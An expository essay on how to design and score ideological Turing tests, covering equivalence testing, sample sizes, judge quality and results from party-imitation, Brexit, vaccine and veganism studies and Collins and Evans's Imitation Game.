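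Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, count this among the most widespread misreadings in the scientific literature. It also affects ordinary Turing tests. In Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), people exchanged messages with a person and a program for five minutes and then said which was the person. Undergraduates judged LLaMa-3.1, which was playing an introverted 19-year-old, to be the person in 49 of 108 conversations. This is not significantly below half, so the model passed by the researchers' criterion, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 55%. The verdict may still be right, since paid online participants chose LLaMa 65% of the time, but the undergraduates' results don't establish it.

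An equivalence test shifts the burden of proof to the imitator. The organisers first choose a margin, say 10 percentage points, as the largest gap they will ignore between how often judges call real statements genuine and how often they call imitations genuine. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a gap of at least 10 points in favour of the real statements and the other to rule out a gap that large in favour of the imitations. The imitator passes only if both tests succeed. At the usual 5% level, this amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between −10 and +10 points.

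The imitator in the example fails in both studies. With 100 judgements of each kind, the 90% interval runs from −3 to 19, so the result is inconclusive. With 1,000 it runs from 4.5 to 11.5, which still crosses the margin. If the margin had been 12 points, the larger study would have shown both a real difference and equivalence. Both can be true because judges may be able to tell the statements apart, but too slightly to matter.

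Organisers also have to decide whether an imitator can do too well. Jones and Bergen's participants chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time, so they could tell the two apart but mistook the model for the human. Flight and Julious (2016), in *Practical guide to sample size calculations*, distinguish equivalence trials from non-inferiority trials, which only have to show that the new option is not worse. In their example, a trial comparing nurse practitioners with doctors, it may not matter if the nurses do better. In an ideological Turing test, non-inferiority is enough to show that someone can pass as a conservative, but not that the imitation is faithful, because a model that seems more conservative than conservatives may be writing a caricature.

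### How many judgements a pass requires

The number of judgements needed for an equivalence test follows from a formula that Sealed Envelope's *Power (sample size) calculators* use for clinical trials. If judges really do call both kinds of statement genuine at the same rate p, and the margin is m, then each arm (real statements and imitations) needs

n = 2(1.645 + 1.282)² × p(1 − p) / m²

The 1.645 comes from the 5% significance level and the 1.282 from a power of 80%, meaning a perfect imitator has an 80% chance of passing. With p = 0.60, the numerator is 4.11. Dividing by 0.05² for a 5-point margin gives about 1,650 judgements per arm. Doubling the margin to 10 points cuts this to a quarter, or about 410.

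These are minimums because few imitators are perfect. If judges call the imitations genuine 2 percentage points less often than the real statements, a test with a 5-point margin needs about 3,300 judgements per arm for an 80% chance of passing. Flight and Julious use a stricter 2.5% significance level for equivalence trials, which raises the original 1,650 judgements to about 2,020.

Agreement ratings need fewer judgements. The ratings Brand and colleagues collected had standard deviations between 1.3 and 2.0 points. With a standard deviation of 1.7 and a margin of half a point on the 7-point scale, a similar calculation gives about 200 ratings per arm.

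All these figures assume independent judgements, but one person's judgements are correlated. A trusting judge who accepts one imitation will probably accept the next. If each judge assesses k imitations, and r is the correlation between two judgements by the same judge, then n judgements are equivalent to only n / [1 + (k − 1)r] independent ones. A hundred judges who assess 16 imitations each make 1,600 judgements, but if r is 0.1, these are equivalent to 640 independent ones. The reduction is usually smaller when every judge assesses both real statements and imitations, because a judge's general trustfulness then raises the acceptance rates for both and mostly cancels out when one rate is subtracted from the other.

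*Bioacoustic Field Research*, a primer for scientists who play recorded calls to primates, says that if you play each of two calls to the same animal 20 times, your sample size is 1. It adds that playing the same two calls to 40 animals tells you about those two recordings, not the types of call they represent. The same applies to statements in an ideological Turing test. If a thousand conservatives all read the same three imitations, their judgments can settle whether those three are convincing, but not whether their author could write another convincing one.

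Brain-imaging researchers have had the same problem. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* points out that most of them would question a comparison of five highly variable people with five others, yet many make the same comparison with pictures or words. Organisers therefore need many statements on many topics, and many genuine adherents to write the real ones. They also need an analysis that allows for differences between judges, writers and statements, as Brand and colleagues' did.

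### Careless judges, short texts and generous margins

Careless judges are a worse problem than small panels, because adding judges or running an equivalence test won't expose them. Suppose attentive judges would call 74% of real statements and 58% of imitations genuine. If half the panel answers at random, the rates become 62% and 54%, and the gap shrinks from 16 points to 8. With a 10-point equivalence margin and enough judges, the imitator passes. Drug researchers have a similar worry about "assay sensitivity", a trial's ability to detect a real difference. Flight and Julious list it among the things to consider when setting a margin.

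Organisers can pay for accuracy, as Experimental History did with bonuses of up to $4. This doesn't work for agreement ratings, which have no right answer. Brand and colleagues instead hid two instructions among the questions, each to tick a particular box. They excluded judges who missed both, and judges who contradicted themselves, for example by both agreeing and disagreeing with the claim that vaccines aren't safe.

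Such checks catch people who aren't reading, but not people who read carefully and know little about the tradition. To catch the second group, organisers need control items, which are imitations that a competent panel should detect. Jones and Bergen used ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist from the 1960s, and participants took it for the person only 23% of the time. They could therefore spot a poor imitator, but control items won't score zero, partly because some participants thought that no AI would be so rude. In a test about conservatism, the controls might include a crude parody and a sincere attempt by someone who knows conservatives only from their opponents' leaflets. The parody tests whether the judges are paying attention, and the sincere attempt is closer to what they will have to detect.

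Short texts make passing easier because they contain less to get wrong. A reader of Experimental History observed that nobody can tell whether a Republican or a Democrat wrote "I am a Republican", and asked how a paragraph was so different. The experimenters had required at least 100 words, and suggested that 1,000 might defeat the fakers but might also make sincere people sound unconvincing. When judges can't tell sincere texts from fake ones, a statistical program can help show whether the texts lack differences or the judges missed them. In that experiment, a program sorted the statements correctly about 70% of the time while the judges did no better than chance, so the judges had missed some differences. These may have been differences of style unrelated to understanding, and organisers would have to check what the program had picked up.

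An organiser who sees the results first can always choose a margin that the imitator meets, so Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends fixing it in advance. The field has no agreed figure, but drug trials suggest an upper limit. Flight and Julious say that the margin in a non-inferiority trial can't exceed the smallest benefit that the established drug reliably has over a placebo, since otherwise a useless drug could pass. Here, the equivalent of a placebo is an ordinary outsider who hasn't specially studied conservatism. If a panel calls such people's imitations genuine only 8 percentage points less often than real statements, a 10-point margin would let almost anyone pass.

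## Experiments with written imitations

People who haven't made a special study of their political opponents can imitate them well in writing, at least in short statements. Experimental History describes an experiment in which Adam Mastroianni, Jason Dana and Kris Nichols recruited 902 American Democrats and Republicans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The researchers randomly assigned each person to write at least 100 words on either why they were a Democrat or why they were a Republican, so about half were pretending. Writers earned a bonus if they convinced most of their readers. Another 746 partisans then each read 16 real and fake statements from both parties, and earned more for judging more of them correctly.

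The researchers published the results in 2024 but collected the statements in 2019. The early collection date is useful because the writers could not have used ChatGPT.

### Democrats and Republicans in a hundred words

Neither Democrats nor Republicans could tell real members of their own party from members of the other party posing as them, and sensitivity was close to zero for both groups. Readers also tended to answer "real", so they accepted too many imitations.

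The sample was large enough to take this result seriously. If the mixture was even, readers judged about 3,000 real statements and 3,000 imitations from their own party. Each reader saw about four of each, so even with a correlation of 0.1 between one reader's judgments, each set of 3,000 is equivalent to about 2,300 independent judgments. An equivalence test with a 5-point margin needs about 1,650. Hundreds of people wrote imitations, so a few gifted writers can't explain the result.

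More surprisingly, readers judged statements from their own party no more accurately than statements from the other, though a Republican might be expected to notice mistakes in a fake Republican statement that a Democrat would miss. Republicans called all four kinds of statement real about equally often. Democrats were more suspicious of statements by supposed Republicans, but they doubted the real ones as well as the fakes, so they were no more accurate.

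Readers also rated how strongly each writer seemed to identify with each party. On average, the imitations sounded just as partisan as the real statements, so the imitators showed no overall tendency to understate partisanship out of reluctance or exaggerate it out of carelessness.

Mastroianni and colleagues then looked for traits that predicted skill at the task and found hardly any. Strong partisans did as well as weak ones, both as writers and as readers. Age, race, gender, education and the politics of the people around them never changed performance by more than 5 percentage points. On average, writers correctly guessed what share of readers would believe them, but an individual writer's guess did not predict that writer's result. Readers who felt sure of a verdict were no more likely to be right.

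The task may have been easy. Americans hear about the two parties constantly, and most know which one supports abortion rights and which one wants less immigration. Writers could also choose their topics. A Democrat posing as a Republican could write about taxes and the border, leave out anything doubtful, and never face a follow-up question. The prompt was also about a party, and explaining why one votes Republican is easier than explaining what conservatism implies for a new law, so a convincing answer to the first question is weak evidence that the writer could answer the second.

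Nichols wrote the program that sorted about 70% of the statements correctly. It used a version of lasso regression, which selects a small set of features that best predicts the answer. Most of the other methods Nichols tried did no better than chance. Adding BERT, an early language model from Google, raised the program's accuracy, but it still made many mistakes.

The program may have detected personal detail rather than politics. A reader who tried the online version of the test recognised one statement as real because it was long and rambling and contained a very specific local anecdote. Imitators have to invent such anecdotes rather than recall them from their own lives.

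In May 2024 the researchers also gave GPT-4, the model then behind the paid version of ChatGPT, the readers' instructions and 48 of the statements. It accepted imitations as genuine even more readily than the human readers did, including a mocking statement by a supposed transgender Democrat in Portland, Oregon. That one should have been easy to spot, though statements that sarcastic were too rare in the collection to explain GPT-4's poor performance. Newer models need their own test, because 48 statements is a small sample and much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4.

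### Brexit, vaccines and veganism

Brand and colleagues measured how much readers agreed with arguments, rather than whether imitations fooled them. They recruited 600 writers, 100 from each side of British disputes over Brexit, Covid-19 vaccines and veganism. Each writer gave three reasons that someone on their own side might offer and three that an opponent might. Another 1,200 people, 200 from each side, then rated their agreement with 60 arguments each on a 7-point scale. Each argument received ratings from ten people on each side, none of whom knew which side its author was on.

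The researchers deliberately asked writers what an opponent might say, rather than for the best case against their own position. They also asked raters whether they agreed with an argument, rather than whether it was good. They assumed that people give many reasons for any position, some of them weak, and wanted to know how familiar people were with the other side's reasons. Someone who steelmanned the other side might therefore do badly by offering an excellent argument that few of its members accept.

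The absolute rule required a rating of at least 6 ("agree"). The relative rule required a rating at least as high as the imitated side's rounded average for its own arguments. Members of the imitated side gave the ratings averaged below.

| Writers | Writing as | Average for real arguments | Average for imitations | Absolute pass rate | Relative pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegans | Non-vegans | 4.49 | 4.46 | 32% | 71% |
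| Non-vegans | Vegans | 6.00 | 5.81 | 71% | 71% |
| Vaccine supporters | Vaccine opponents | 5.57 | 5.00 | 49% | 54% |
| Vaccine opponents | Vaccine supporters | 5.96 | 5.21 | 54% | 54% |
| Brexit Leavers | Remainers | 5.12 | 4.88 | 46% | 64% |
| Brexit Remainers | Leavers | 5.23 | 4.97 | 44% | 66% |

The relative rule lowers the pass mark for vegans writing as non-vegans from 6 to 4, because the non-vegans who rated them gave even their own side's arguments middling marks. Counting marks of 4 and 5 as passes accounts for the difference of 39 percentage points between the two pass rates. For non-vegans writing as vegans, the pass mark is 6 under both rules, because vegans gave their own side's arguments an average of 6.00.

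The two relative rates of 71% are therefore less alike than they look. Vegans mostly agreed with the non-vegans' imitations, while non-vegans mostly did not disagree with the vegans' imitations. Rounding matters a great deal here as well. Had the non-vegans' average been 4.51 rather than 4.49, the bar would have been 5, and the vegans' pass rate would have fallen to somewhere between 32% and 71%. (The rounding also leaves a small puzzle. Vaccine opponents' average of 5.57 rounds up to 6, so the two rules should give vaccine supporters the same pass rate, but the published rates are 49% and 54%.)

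The veganism results have a worse problem, because non-vegans agreed with arguments for veganism slightly more than with arguments for their own side, giving them an average of 4.55. A vegan who ignored the instructions and argued for veganism would have scored about as well as one who imitated a non-vegan perfectly. Vegans, by contrast, gave the arguments against veganism an average of only 2.27. Non-vegans probably rated the other side so highly because "non-vegan" is hardly a view and covers almost everyone, including many people who admire vegans but eat animal products. The agreement criterion only works if adherents agree with their own side's arguments more than with the other side's, which organisers can check before they score any imitations.

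Pass rates are also hard to interpret because the relative bar is an average, so many real arguments fall below it. Brand and colleagues accept that a rate between 54% and 71% could count as a surprising success or a surprising failure. Average agreement is easier to interpret. In all six comparisons, the imitated side agreed with imitations a little less than with real arguments. The gap was about a quarter of a point for both sides of Brexit and smaller for veganism. On vaccines, it was 0.57 points for supporters imitating opponents and 0.75 for opponents imitating supporters. With a margin of half a point, the Brexit writers would look close enough on these averages, but the vaccine writers would not.

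### What the editing did

Before anyone rated the arguments, the researchers edited them. Many writers had used the third person, which the researchers changed to the first, so "they might be scared of needles" became "I am scared of needles". The researchers also removed the sarcasm and insults that many writers had added. For example, one writer described vaccine opponents as idiots who expected to become magnetic or to have trackers in them. The edited version removed the insult and stated these expectations in the first person.

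This almost certainly raised the pass rates. A vaccine opponent is unlikely to agree with a sentence that calls vaccine opponents idiots, whatever else it contains. The change to the first person probably helped too, since it removed hedges such as "might" and the sign that an outsider was speaking. Measuring the size of the effect would require ratings of the unedited versions as well.

The responses were edited to keep tone from giving away the writer's side. But removing the insult from the sentence about magnetism still leaves a belief that most vaccine opponents would probably reject. The published rates therefore measure whether writers knew the other side's reasons, but do not show whether they could have sustained the imitation. The instructions asked them only to imagine what an opponent might say in conversation, and they earned nothing extra for being believed. Mastroianni's writers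 had money at stake and produced little sarcasm, so perhaps some of the British writers could have avoided it too.

### Passing and attitudes to opponents

Brand and colleagues also asked the writers on Brexit and veganism what they thought of their opponents. Those who passed were more likely to say that the other side had good reasons, and less likely to call it ignorant or immoral. On Brexit the difference was tiny. 41% of those who passed rejected the idea that their opponents were ignorant, compared with 38% of those who failed.

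On veganism, 70% of those who passed under the absolute rule rejected the idea that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44% of those who failed. Under the relative rule, the figures were 58% and 56%. Most of the gap under the absolute rule probably arose because about seven in ten passes came from non-vegans, who tended to agree with vegans' arguments and presumably thought fairly well of vegans. Under the relative rule, vegans and non-vegans passed equally often.

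Even for the small remaining link, causation could go in either direction. People who think well of their opponents may try harder to represent them, or learning the other side's reasons may lead people to think better of that side.

Practice didn't help either, though the researchers had expected it to. Writers who read about the topic at least most months, or discussed it that often with people who disagreed, were no more likely to pass. On vaccines, those who often had such discussions passed slightly less often. On veganism, writers who often read about or discussed the topic were less likely to pass the absolute rule. That may only be because vegans read and talk about veganism more than non-vegans do, and the absolute rule was harder for vegans to pass. The measure was crude, since people estimated their own reading, and regularly reading hostile articles counted as research. Still,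 asking how familiar someone is with a debate is evidently a poor substitute for testing them.

*The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2025) tested whether imitating the other side makes people feel warmer towards those who disagree with them. In the study, 203 American students defended either their own position or the opposite one, in an essay or an online debate, and were paid for seeming sincere and arguing well. Students who wrote essays for the other side felt 0.45 standard deviations warmer towards people who disagreed with them immediately afterwards, but the effect disappeared within weeks. Among students who debated for the other side, the effect was 0.26 standard deviations at first and 0.37 at the follow-up. Only 52 students wrote essays, and they did so a year after the debates, so the comparison between formats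 is shaky.

Students whose imitations convinced the judges did not grow more sympathetic to their opponents than the other students did. A convincing imitation by a grader is therefore not evidence that the exercise made the grader more sympathetic. Gamba and colleagues also let students prepare with language models, so some judges may have been assessing a model's description of the other side instead of a student's understanding of it.

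Imitating an opponent can make people less open to the opponent's view. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Putting Yourself in Their Shoes May Make You Less Open*, the researcher Catapano says that people who take the other side's perspective write arguments that side might really use, but they became less receptive to the view than a control group. Catapano thinks this happens because such arguments appeal to the other side's values, which the writer doesn't share. Someone who imitates a religious conservative faithfully has to argue from God's design, and may conclude that the case depends on a premise they reject.

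### The most common arguments about ObamaCare

In *The straw man effect* (2022), Mike Yeomans asked supporters and opponents of ObamaCare, the 2010 American health insurance law, to describe the most common arguments for and against it, and rewarded them for doing it well. He then used language-processing software to measure how the imitations differed from the genuine arguments. Partisans had only a limited ability to reproduce the other side's case, and their versions were unrepresentative of what that side said.

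Experimental History suggests that the studies disagree because they covered different issues, or because listing arguments differs from writing a whole statement. The issue may well matter, since Americans hear every day why people are Republicans, while opponents of a health insurance law object to different provisions. The format can't be the whole explanation, because Brand's writers also listed short arguments and did rather well.

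A larger part of the disagreement comes from the scoring. People in both experiments had trouble telling genuine writing from imitations, but software found differences between the two. Nichols's program found them in Mastroianni's party statements, and Yeomans's software found them in the arguments Yeomans collected. Mastroianni and colleagues took the readers' failure as a sign that the parties understand each other, while Yeomans took the measured differences as a sign that they don't.

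The instructions also set different tasks, because a statement about why one is a Republican needs only a reason that some Republicans have, while describing the most common arguments against ObamaCare requires knowing which ones are common. Brand's agreement ratings don't measure that knowledge either, because people can agree with an argument they would never have thought of using. An opponent of ObamaCare might accept that the law created too much paperwork but care almost entirely about its cost. An imitator who wrote only about paperwork would get good marks for agreement and still misrepresent the opposition.

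The imitations in *The straw man effect* were also less extreme than the genuine arguments, although straw men would be expected to be more extreme. A 1972 experiment by Dawes, Singer and Lemons found the reverse. Students who supported the Vietnam War (hawks) and students who opposed it (doves) wrote statements that a typical hawk or dove on campus would endorse. Other students then accepted or rejected the statements attributed to their own side. According to Bet On It's *A Hawk-Dove Ideological Turing Test*, hawks rejected 16 of the 40 statements by doves as too extreme, compared with 11 of 40 by fellow hawks. Doves rejected 9 of 40 by hawks and 8 of 40 by fellow doves. Most of the exaggeration therefore came from doves writing as hawks.

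Incentives may explain part of the difference. Dawes and colleagues thought that people might exaggerate an opponent's position because that makes the opponent's arguments seem weaker. Caplan, who writes Bet On It, argues that a well-designed ideological Turing test creates the opposite incentive, since people are more credible when they reject a position they have described accurately. Yeomans and Mastroianni both rewarded good imitations, and the imitators didn't exaggerate in either experiment. Yeomans's imitators may have overcorrected, because people trying hard to be fair might leave out the angriest arguments that real opponents make.

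Yeomans also found that politically sophisticated people described their own side better than less sophisticated people did, but were no better at describing their opponents. This fits Brand's experiment, where reading and discussion brought no benefit, and Mastroianni's, where education had only small effects. People who know a lot about politics seem to know mostly their own side's case.

### Moral stereotypes

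The good results from written imitation also seem at odds with surveys in which partisans misjudge each other. Experimental History mentions several. Democrats underestimate how many Republicans think sexism exists and immigration can be good. Republicans overestimate how many Democrats want open borders and socialism. Members of both parties say they love democracy and the other party doesn't.

Mastroianni and colleagues have two complaints about such surveys. First, some respondents use the questions to vent, so a Democrat who attributes a monstrous opinion to most Republicans may only mean that he dislikes them. Second, researchers can't draw a random sample of all possible questions, so they choose which to ask and probably favour those on which they expect large errors. Someone with the opposite preference could publish just as many papers about how accurately the parties see each other.

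The complaint about venting applies less to *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* (Graham, Nosek and Haidt, 2012). The researchers gave 2,212 visitors to a research website a questionnaire on five moral concerns: harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. Participants answered some parts as themselves and others as a typical liberal or conservative would. The researchers could then compare these predictions with liberals' and conservatives' own answers.

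Participants of all kinds correctly predicted that liberals care more than conservatives about harm and fairness, and that conservatives care more about the other three concerns. But they overestimated the size of the differences. Liberals and conservatives differed by an average of 0.57 points on a six-point scale, while participants predicted a difference of 1.41. Participants may have read "typical" as meaning a party-line believer rather than an average one, but even people who placed themselves at the extreme ends of the political scale differed by only 0.98.

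Liberals made the largest errors by underestimating how much conservatives care about harm and fairness. When asked how relevant harm is to deciding right and wrong, liberals and conservatives differed by 0.57 points, while conservatives predicted a difference of 0.58 and liberals predicted 1.78. Liberals were the least accurate overall, about both their own side and conservatives. However, the participants were volunteers, and Graham and colleagues warn that the conservative participants may have known more liberals than most conservatives do.

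Venting can't easily explain why conservatives underestimated how much other conservatives care about harm and fairness, since that doesn't insult liberals. Moderates held much the same stereotypes, though they had no obvious side to favour. The complaint about the choice of questions still has some force, because the questionnaire covers concerns on which earlier research had found that liberals and conservatives differ. But the predicted differences were also larger than the actual differences in a nationally representative survey of 1,001 people, which served as a second standard of comparison.

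### Convincing statements and wrong proportions

People can write a convincing statement while holding false beliefs about the group they are imitating, because those beliefs may never come up. A Republican who thinks that most Democrats want open borders can pose as a Democrat by writing about health care and abortion. The statement would contain no errors for readers to notice. A survey question about open borders would expose the false belief.

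A false belief about how common an opinion is can also go unnoticed when it does affect the statement. Suppose a liberal believes that 70% of conservatives who support banning lab-grown meat do so for religious reasons, when the true figure is 20%. Posing as a supporter of the ban, the liberal writes that God made cattle and that laboratories should not try to replace them. Some conservatives do say this, so a judge has no reason to call the statement fake. The judge only has to decide whether a conservative could have written it, and cannot tell from a single statement how many conservatives would have.

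The error becomes visible when many statements are compared. If a hundred liberals share the misconception, about 70 of their imitations will give religious reasons, compared with 20 of a hundred real statements. A program that labeled every religious statement fake and every other statement real would then be right about 70% of the imitations and 80% of the real statements, or 75% overall, even if a conservative could have written any of the imitations. Nichols's program may have worked partly in this way, but it may equally have relied on anecdotes or other features of style.

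Human judges could use the same rule only if they knew the true proportions, and Graham's results suggest that they often don't. If conservative judges also believe that most supporters of the ban are religious, a large number of religious statements won't make them suspicious. Conservatives in Graham's study did share the liberals' stereotype of conservatives as unconcerned about harm and fairness, though in a milder form. This would help explain why Mastroianni's readers had no advantage in judging their own party. Republicans know their own reasons, and perhaps those of some friends, but they learn about other Republicans from much the same news and caricatures as Democrats do.

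These experiments bear on the distinction Kierans and colleagues drew between predicting how a population's judgments are distributed and producing a judgment with a justification. Mastroianni's test required only a plausible judgment and some reasons for it. Survey participants estimated distributions or averages. Yeomans's task combined the two, because his participants had to supply arguments and also know which ones were common. Since a person can be good at one and bad at the other, different results in these studies need not contradict each other.

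A panel that reads one statement at a time cannot judge whether an imitator has the proportions right, however well it knows the tradition, so an organiser has to test this directly. The organiser can have the imitator write twenty short statements that together represent the range of conservative opinion on a question, then compare the mix of reasons with that in statements by a random sample of conservatives. The organiser can also ask the imitator for percentages and check them against a survey.

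## Experiments with live questioning

Mastroianni's writers could choose their own topics and never had to answer a question. The Imitation Game, a research method that the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans developed at Cardiff University, removes both advantages. A member of some group types questions to two hidden people, one a fellow member and the other an outsider posing as one, then says which is which. The format resembles Caplan's chat room, but Collins was already experimenting with it in the late 1980s, when he tried and failed to show that women were better than men at spotting men who posed as women. He and Evans have since used it to study gender, sexuality, religion and disability, but rarely politics.

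### Interactional expertise

Collins and Evans wanted to measure interactional expertise, which is command of the language a group uses to discuss its practice, acquired by talking with its members without taking part. They contrast it with contributory expertise, the ability to do the practice itself. In *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, Collins (2004) argued that someone could learn to say everything that can be said about riding a bicycle without ever having ridden one. Sports coaches who never played the sport rely on interactional expertise, and so would a liberal who grades answers about conservatism.

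*Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reprints an argument from 2000 that shows how demanding the idea is. Collins, who is not a physicist but had spent years among researchers trying to detect gravitational waves, was arguing with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build detectors four kilometres long. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to the level LIGO needed, and that the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype used "power recycling", as the large detectors would. It did not, so Collins suggested that power recycling might introduce noise that the prototype could not have revealed. Barish agreed that it might, though he considered such noise a technical nuisance. Collins had taken his general case from a disaffected LIGO scientist, but he had to apply it to Barish's point on the spot.

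Collins and Evans also defend a stronger claim, that someone with only interactional expertise can in principle become indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test that uses language alone. They call this a bold conjecture and admit it is hard to test, because people who fail may not have spent enough time with the group and people who pass may have picked up some of the practice. Selinger and Mix (2004), in *On interactional expertise*, complained that Collins had broadened the category so much that it put activists, journalists and sociologists on the same level.

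### One round of the game

The simplest version needs three people and takes about an hour (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2017, *The Imitation Game and the Nature of Mixed Methods*). The judge invents the questions, usually six to eight. The organisers encourage judges to ask about experiences they believe only their own group has, and to ask for examples, details or reasons. They discourage judges from trying to sense who is lying, because the verdict should depend on what the answers show about the group.

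Both hidden players answer each question. The judge compares the two answers, says who seems to be the imitator, states a confidence from 1 to 4 and writes down a reason. The next question can follow up on a weak answer. After the last question, the judge gives a final verdict on the whole dialogue, again with a confidence and a reason. The score depends on this verdict.

Evans, Collins and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Imitation Game as a method for comparative research*, calculate the judges' success as an identification ratio:

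IR = (right − wrong) / (right + wrong + don't know)

Only verdicts with a confidence of 3 or 4 count as right or wrong. Any verdict with a confidence of 1 or 2 counts as "don't know". The imitators' success is the pass rate:

Pass rate = 1 − IR

In one set of games at the University of Granada, women posed as men. The male judges gave 82 right verdicts, 49 wrong ones and 72 don't-knows, so the identification ratio was (82 − 49)/203, or 0.16, and the pass rate was 84%. Only 24% of the verdicts were confidently wrong, so the pass rate is not the share of judges the women fooled. A pass rate of 100% means that right and wrong verdicts were equally common, as expected if the judges were guessing.

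Counting low-confidence verdicts as don't-knows can distort the pass rate. Collins and colleagues point out that hesitant judges don't affect the rate as long as equal numbers of would-be right and wrong verdicts become don't-knows. That assumption is reasonable if judges hesitate only when they would otherwise be guessing. But suppose 80 of 100 judges are right and 20 are wrong, which gives a pass rate of 40%. If half of each group are too timid to claim a confidence of 3, there are 40 right verdicts, 10 wrong and 50 don't-knows, and the pass rate rises to 70%. An organiser who wants to certify a grader should therefore also publish the share of correct verdicts regardless of confidence.

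### Colour blindness and perfect pitch

Collins and Evans began testing interactional expertise in 2004 with colour-blind people and people who have perfect pitch, the ability to name a note without hearing another for comparison. Colour-blind people should be better at posing as people with normal colour vision than the reverse, because they have spent their lives among people who talk about red and green, while people with normal colour vision seldom hear what it is like to be colour-blind. With perfect pitch, the minority are the people who have the ability, so they should be better at posing as people without it than those people are at posing as them.

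*What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (Mind Hacks, 2008) quotes Collins as writing that judges could not distinguish colour-blind people from those who see colour normally. More generally, *Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2006) found that judges could not tell people well versed in a group's language from full members, but could detect people who were not well versed in it. The asymmetry was even clearer in later games, where the pass rate was 86% for blind people posing as sighted and 13% for sighted people posing as blind.

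The asymmetry supports the method. Judges catch imitators when the roles are reversed and the format stays the same, so their failure to catch them in the original game doesn't happen simply because the typed answers are too short or the judges too careless. The reversed game therefore serves the same purpose as the control items that a written test needs.

Reversing the roles is not a perfect control, because it also changes who asks the questions. Blind people often have to explain their lives to sighted people and know what sighted people get wrong, whereas most sighted people have never had to think of a question that only a sighted person could answer. Some of the asymmetry may come from blind judges asking better questions. In *The Modified Imitation Game*, Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) worried that judges' questions would differ in difficulty, and gave all their participants the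 same question.

### Collins among the physicists

Collins took the test himself in a game that became public in 2006. One gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, and Collins and a second gravitational-wave physicist answered them by email. Nine more specialists read the answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven could not decide, and two chose Collins as the real physicist (Collins 2016, *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*). If those two were confident, the pass rate was 122%, because the formula goes above 100% when wrong verdicts outnumber right ones.

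The rules helped him by banning mathematical questions. The organisers also edited out signs of style, and nobody asked about his doctoral supervisor. Collins and Evans defend the ban by arguing that physicists do not do calculations in meetings or when judging grant proposals. A physicist who reviewed their book for Physics World (*Spot the physicist*, 2008) put this argument to an experimenter in the field, who replied that mathematics was central to the work. The reviewer would also rather have a physicist from another field referee a technical paper than a sociologist who had passed the test. All nine judges read the same seven pairs of answers, so the result depends heavily on which questions were set and on who the other player was.

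In 2015, after years of less contact with the field, Collins tried again. He answered eight questions along with three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers or astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Markers gave each answer between 1 and 4 points, for a maximum total of 32. Four months after writing his own answers, Collins also marked the full set, including his own.

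| Who answered | Average mark from four other gravitational-wave physicists | Mark from Collins |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 23 |
| Collins | 25 | 28 |
| Other physicists | 19 | 13 |
| Social scientists | 17 | 11 |

The other physicists did little better than the social scientists. This counts somewhat against the reviewer, although these questions again left out most of what a physicist does with mathematics. Two more social scientists, who knew little about the field, gave everyone marks between 17 and 20.

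Collins's marking helps show whether someone who can pass can also grade. He separated the specialists from everyone else, much as the physicists did. But he gave the specialists four points less than their colleagues gave them, and when he checked why, he found that he was partly at fault. One question asked why a future detector should be underground. Collins thought that the main gravitational disturbance came from changes in air density caused by wind, and he marked the physicists down for saying otherwise. His answer had been right ten years earlier, but the field had since concluded that tiny seismic ripples in the ground mattered more, and he had missed the change.

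A grader can therefore pass with 25 points out of 32, when real specialists average 27, and still mark correct answers wrong with complete confidence. This result comes from one man and eight questions, but the cause of the error is probably common. Certificates should also expire, because political traditions change. A grader certified in 2023 would have learned about conservatism before any state had banned lab-grown meat.

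Collins had also lost track of whom to take seriously. In 1996 Joseph Weber, a pioneer of the field, published a paper claiming that gravitational waves coincided with bursts of gamma rays. To an outsider it looked like a candidate for a Nobel Prize, but when Collins asked around, he found he was the only person who had read it, because Weber had lost all credibility with his colleagues. A grader of answers about conservatism likewise needs to know whom conservatives take seriously, to avoid treating a columnist they ignore as an authority on what they think.

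### Posing as a Christian in seven countries

For larger studies, the Cardiff group split the game into steps. Members of both groups first play live games, which supply sets of questions and genuine answers. About 200 new imitators then answer these questions in an online survey. Software pairs each imitator's answers with the genuine ones, and new judges from the imitated group read the resulting dialogues, each of which gets two verdicts. These verdicts determine the pass rate, but the judges ask no questions themselves, and the imitators answer questions from real members without facing follow-ups.

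Evans and colleagues used this version to study religion among students in seven European countries. They predicted that non-Christians would pass as practising Christians more easily in religious countries than in secular ones, because everyone in a religious country hears Christians talk about their faith. They also predicted that pass rates would differ less within each group of countries than between the two groups. Surveys put Italy and Poland in the religious group. The researchers returned to five of the cities, mostly after about a year but within five months in Cardiff.

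| City | People in the country who called religion important in daily life (Gallup, 2009) | Pass rate, first visit | Pass rate, second visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palermo, Italy | 72% | 99% | no visit |
| Wrocław, Poland | 75% | 93% | no visit |
| Budapest, Hungary | 39% | 84% | 59% |
| Cardiff, UK | 27% | 74% | 61% |
| Helsinki, Finland | 28% | 65% | 64% |
| Trondheim, Norway | 21% | 57% | 38% |
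| Rotterdam, Netherlands | 33% | 24% | 17% |

The first prediction held, since both religious countries had higher rates than all the secular ones. The second failed because the gap between Rotterdam and Cardiff was much larger than the gap between Cardiff and Wrocław. Nothing in the surveys had led Evans and colleagues to expect the Dutch result, but a Dutch colleague helped them explain it. Rotterdam lies near the Dutch "Bible Belt", where orthodox Protestants have their own schools, newspaper and political party, and the university may draw many students from there. Outsiders would seldom hear such people talk about their faith. The explanation is plausible, and the second visit confirmed the low rate, but the researchers arrived at the explanation only after seeing the result.

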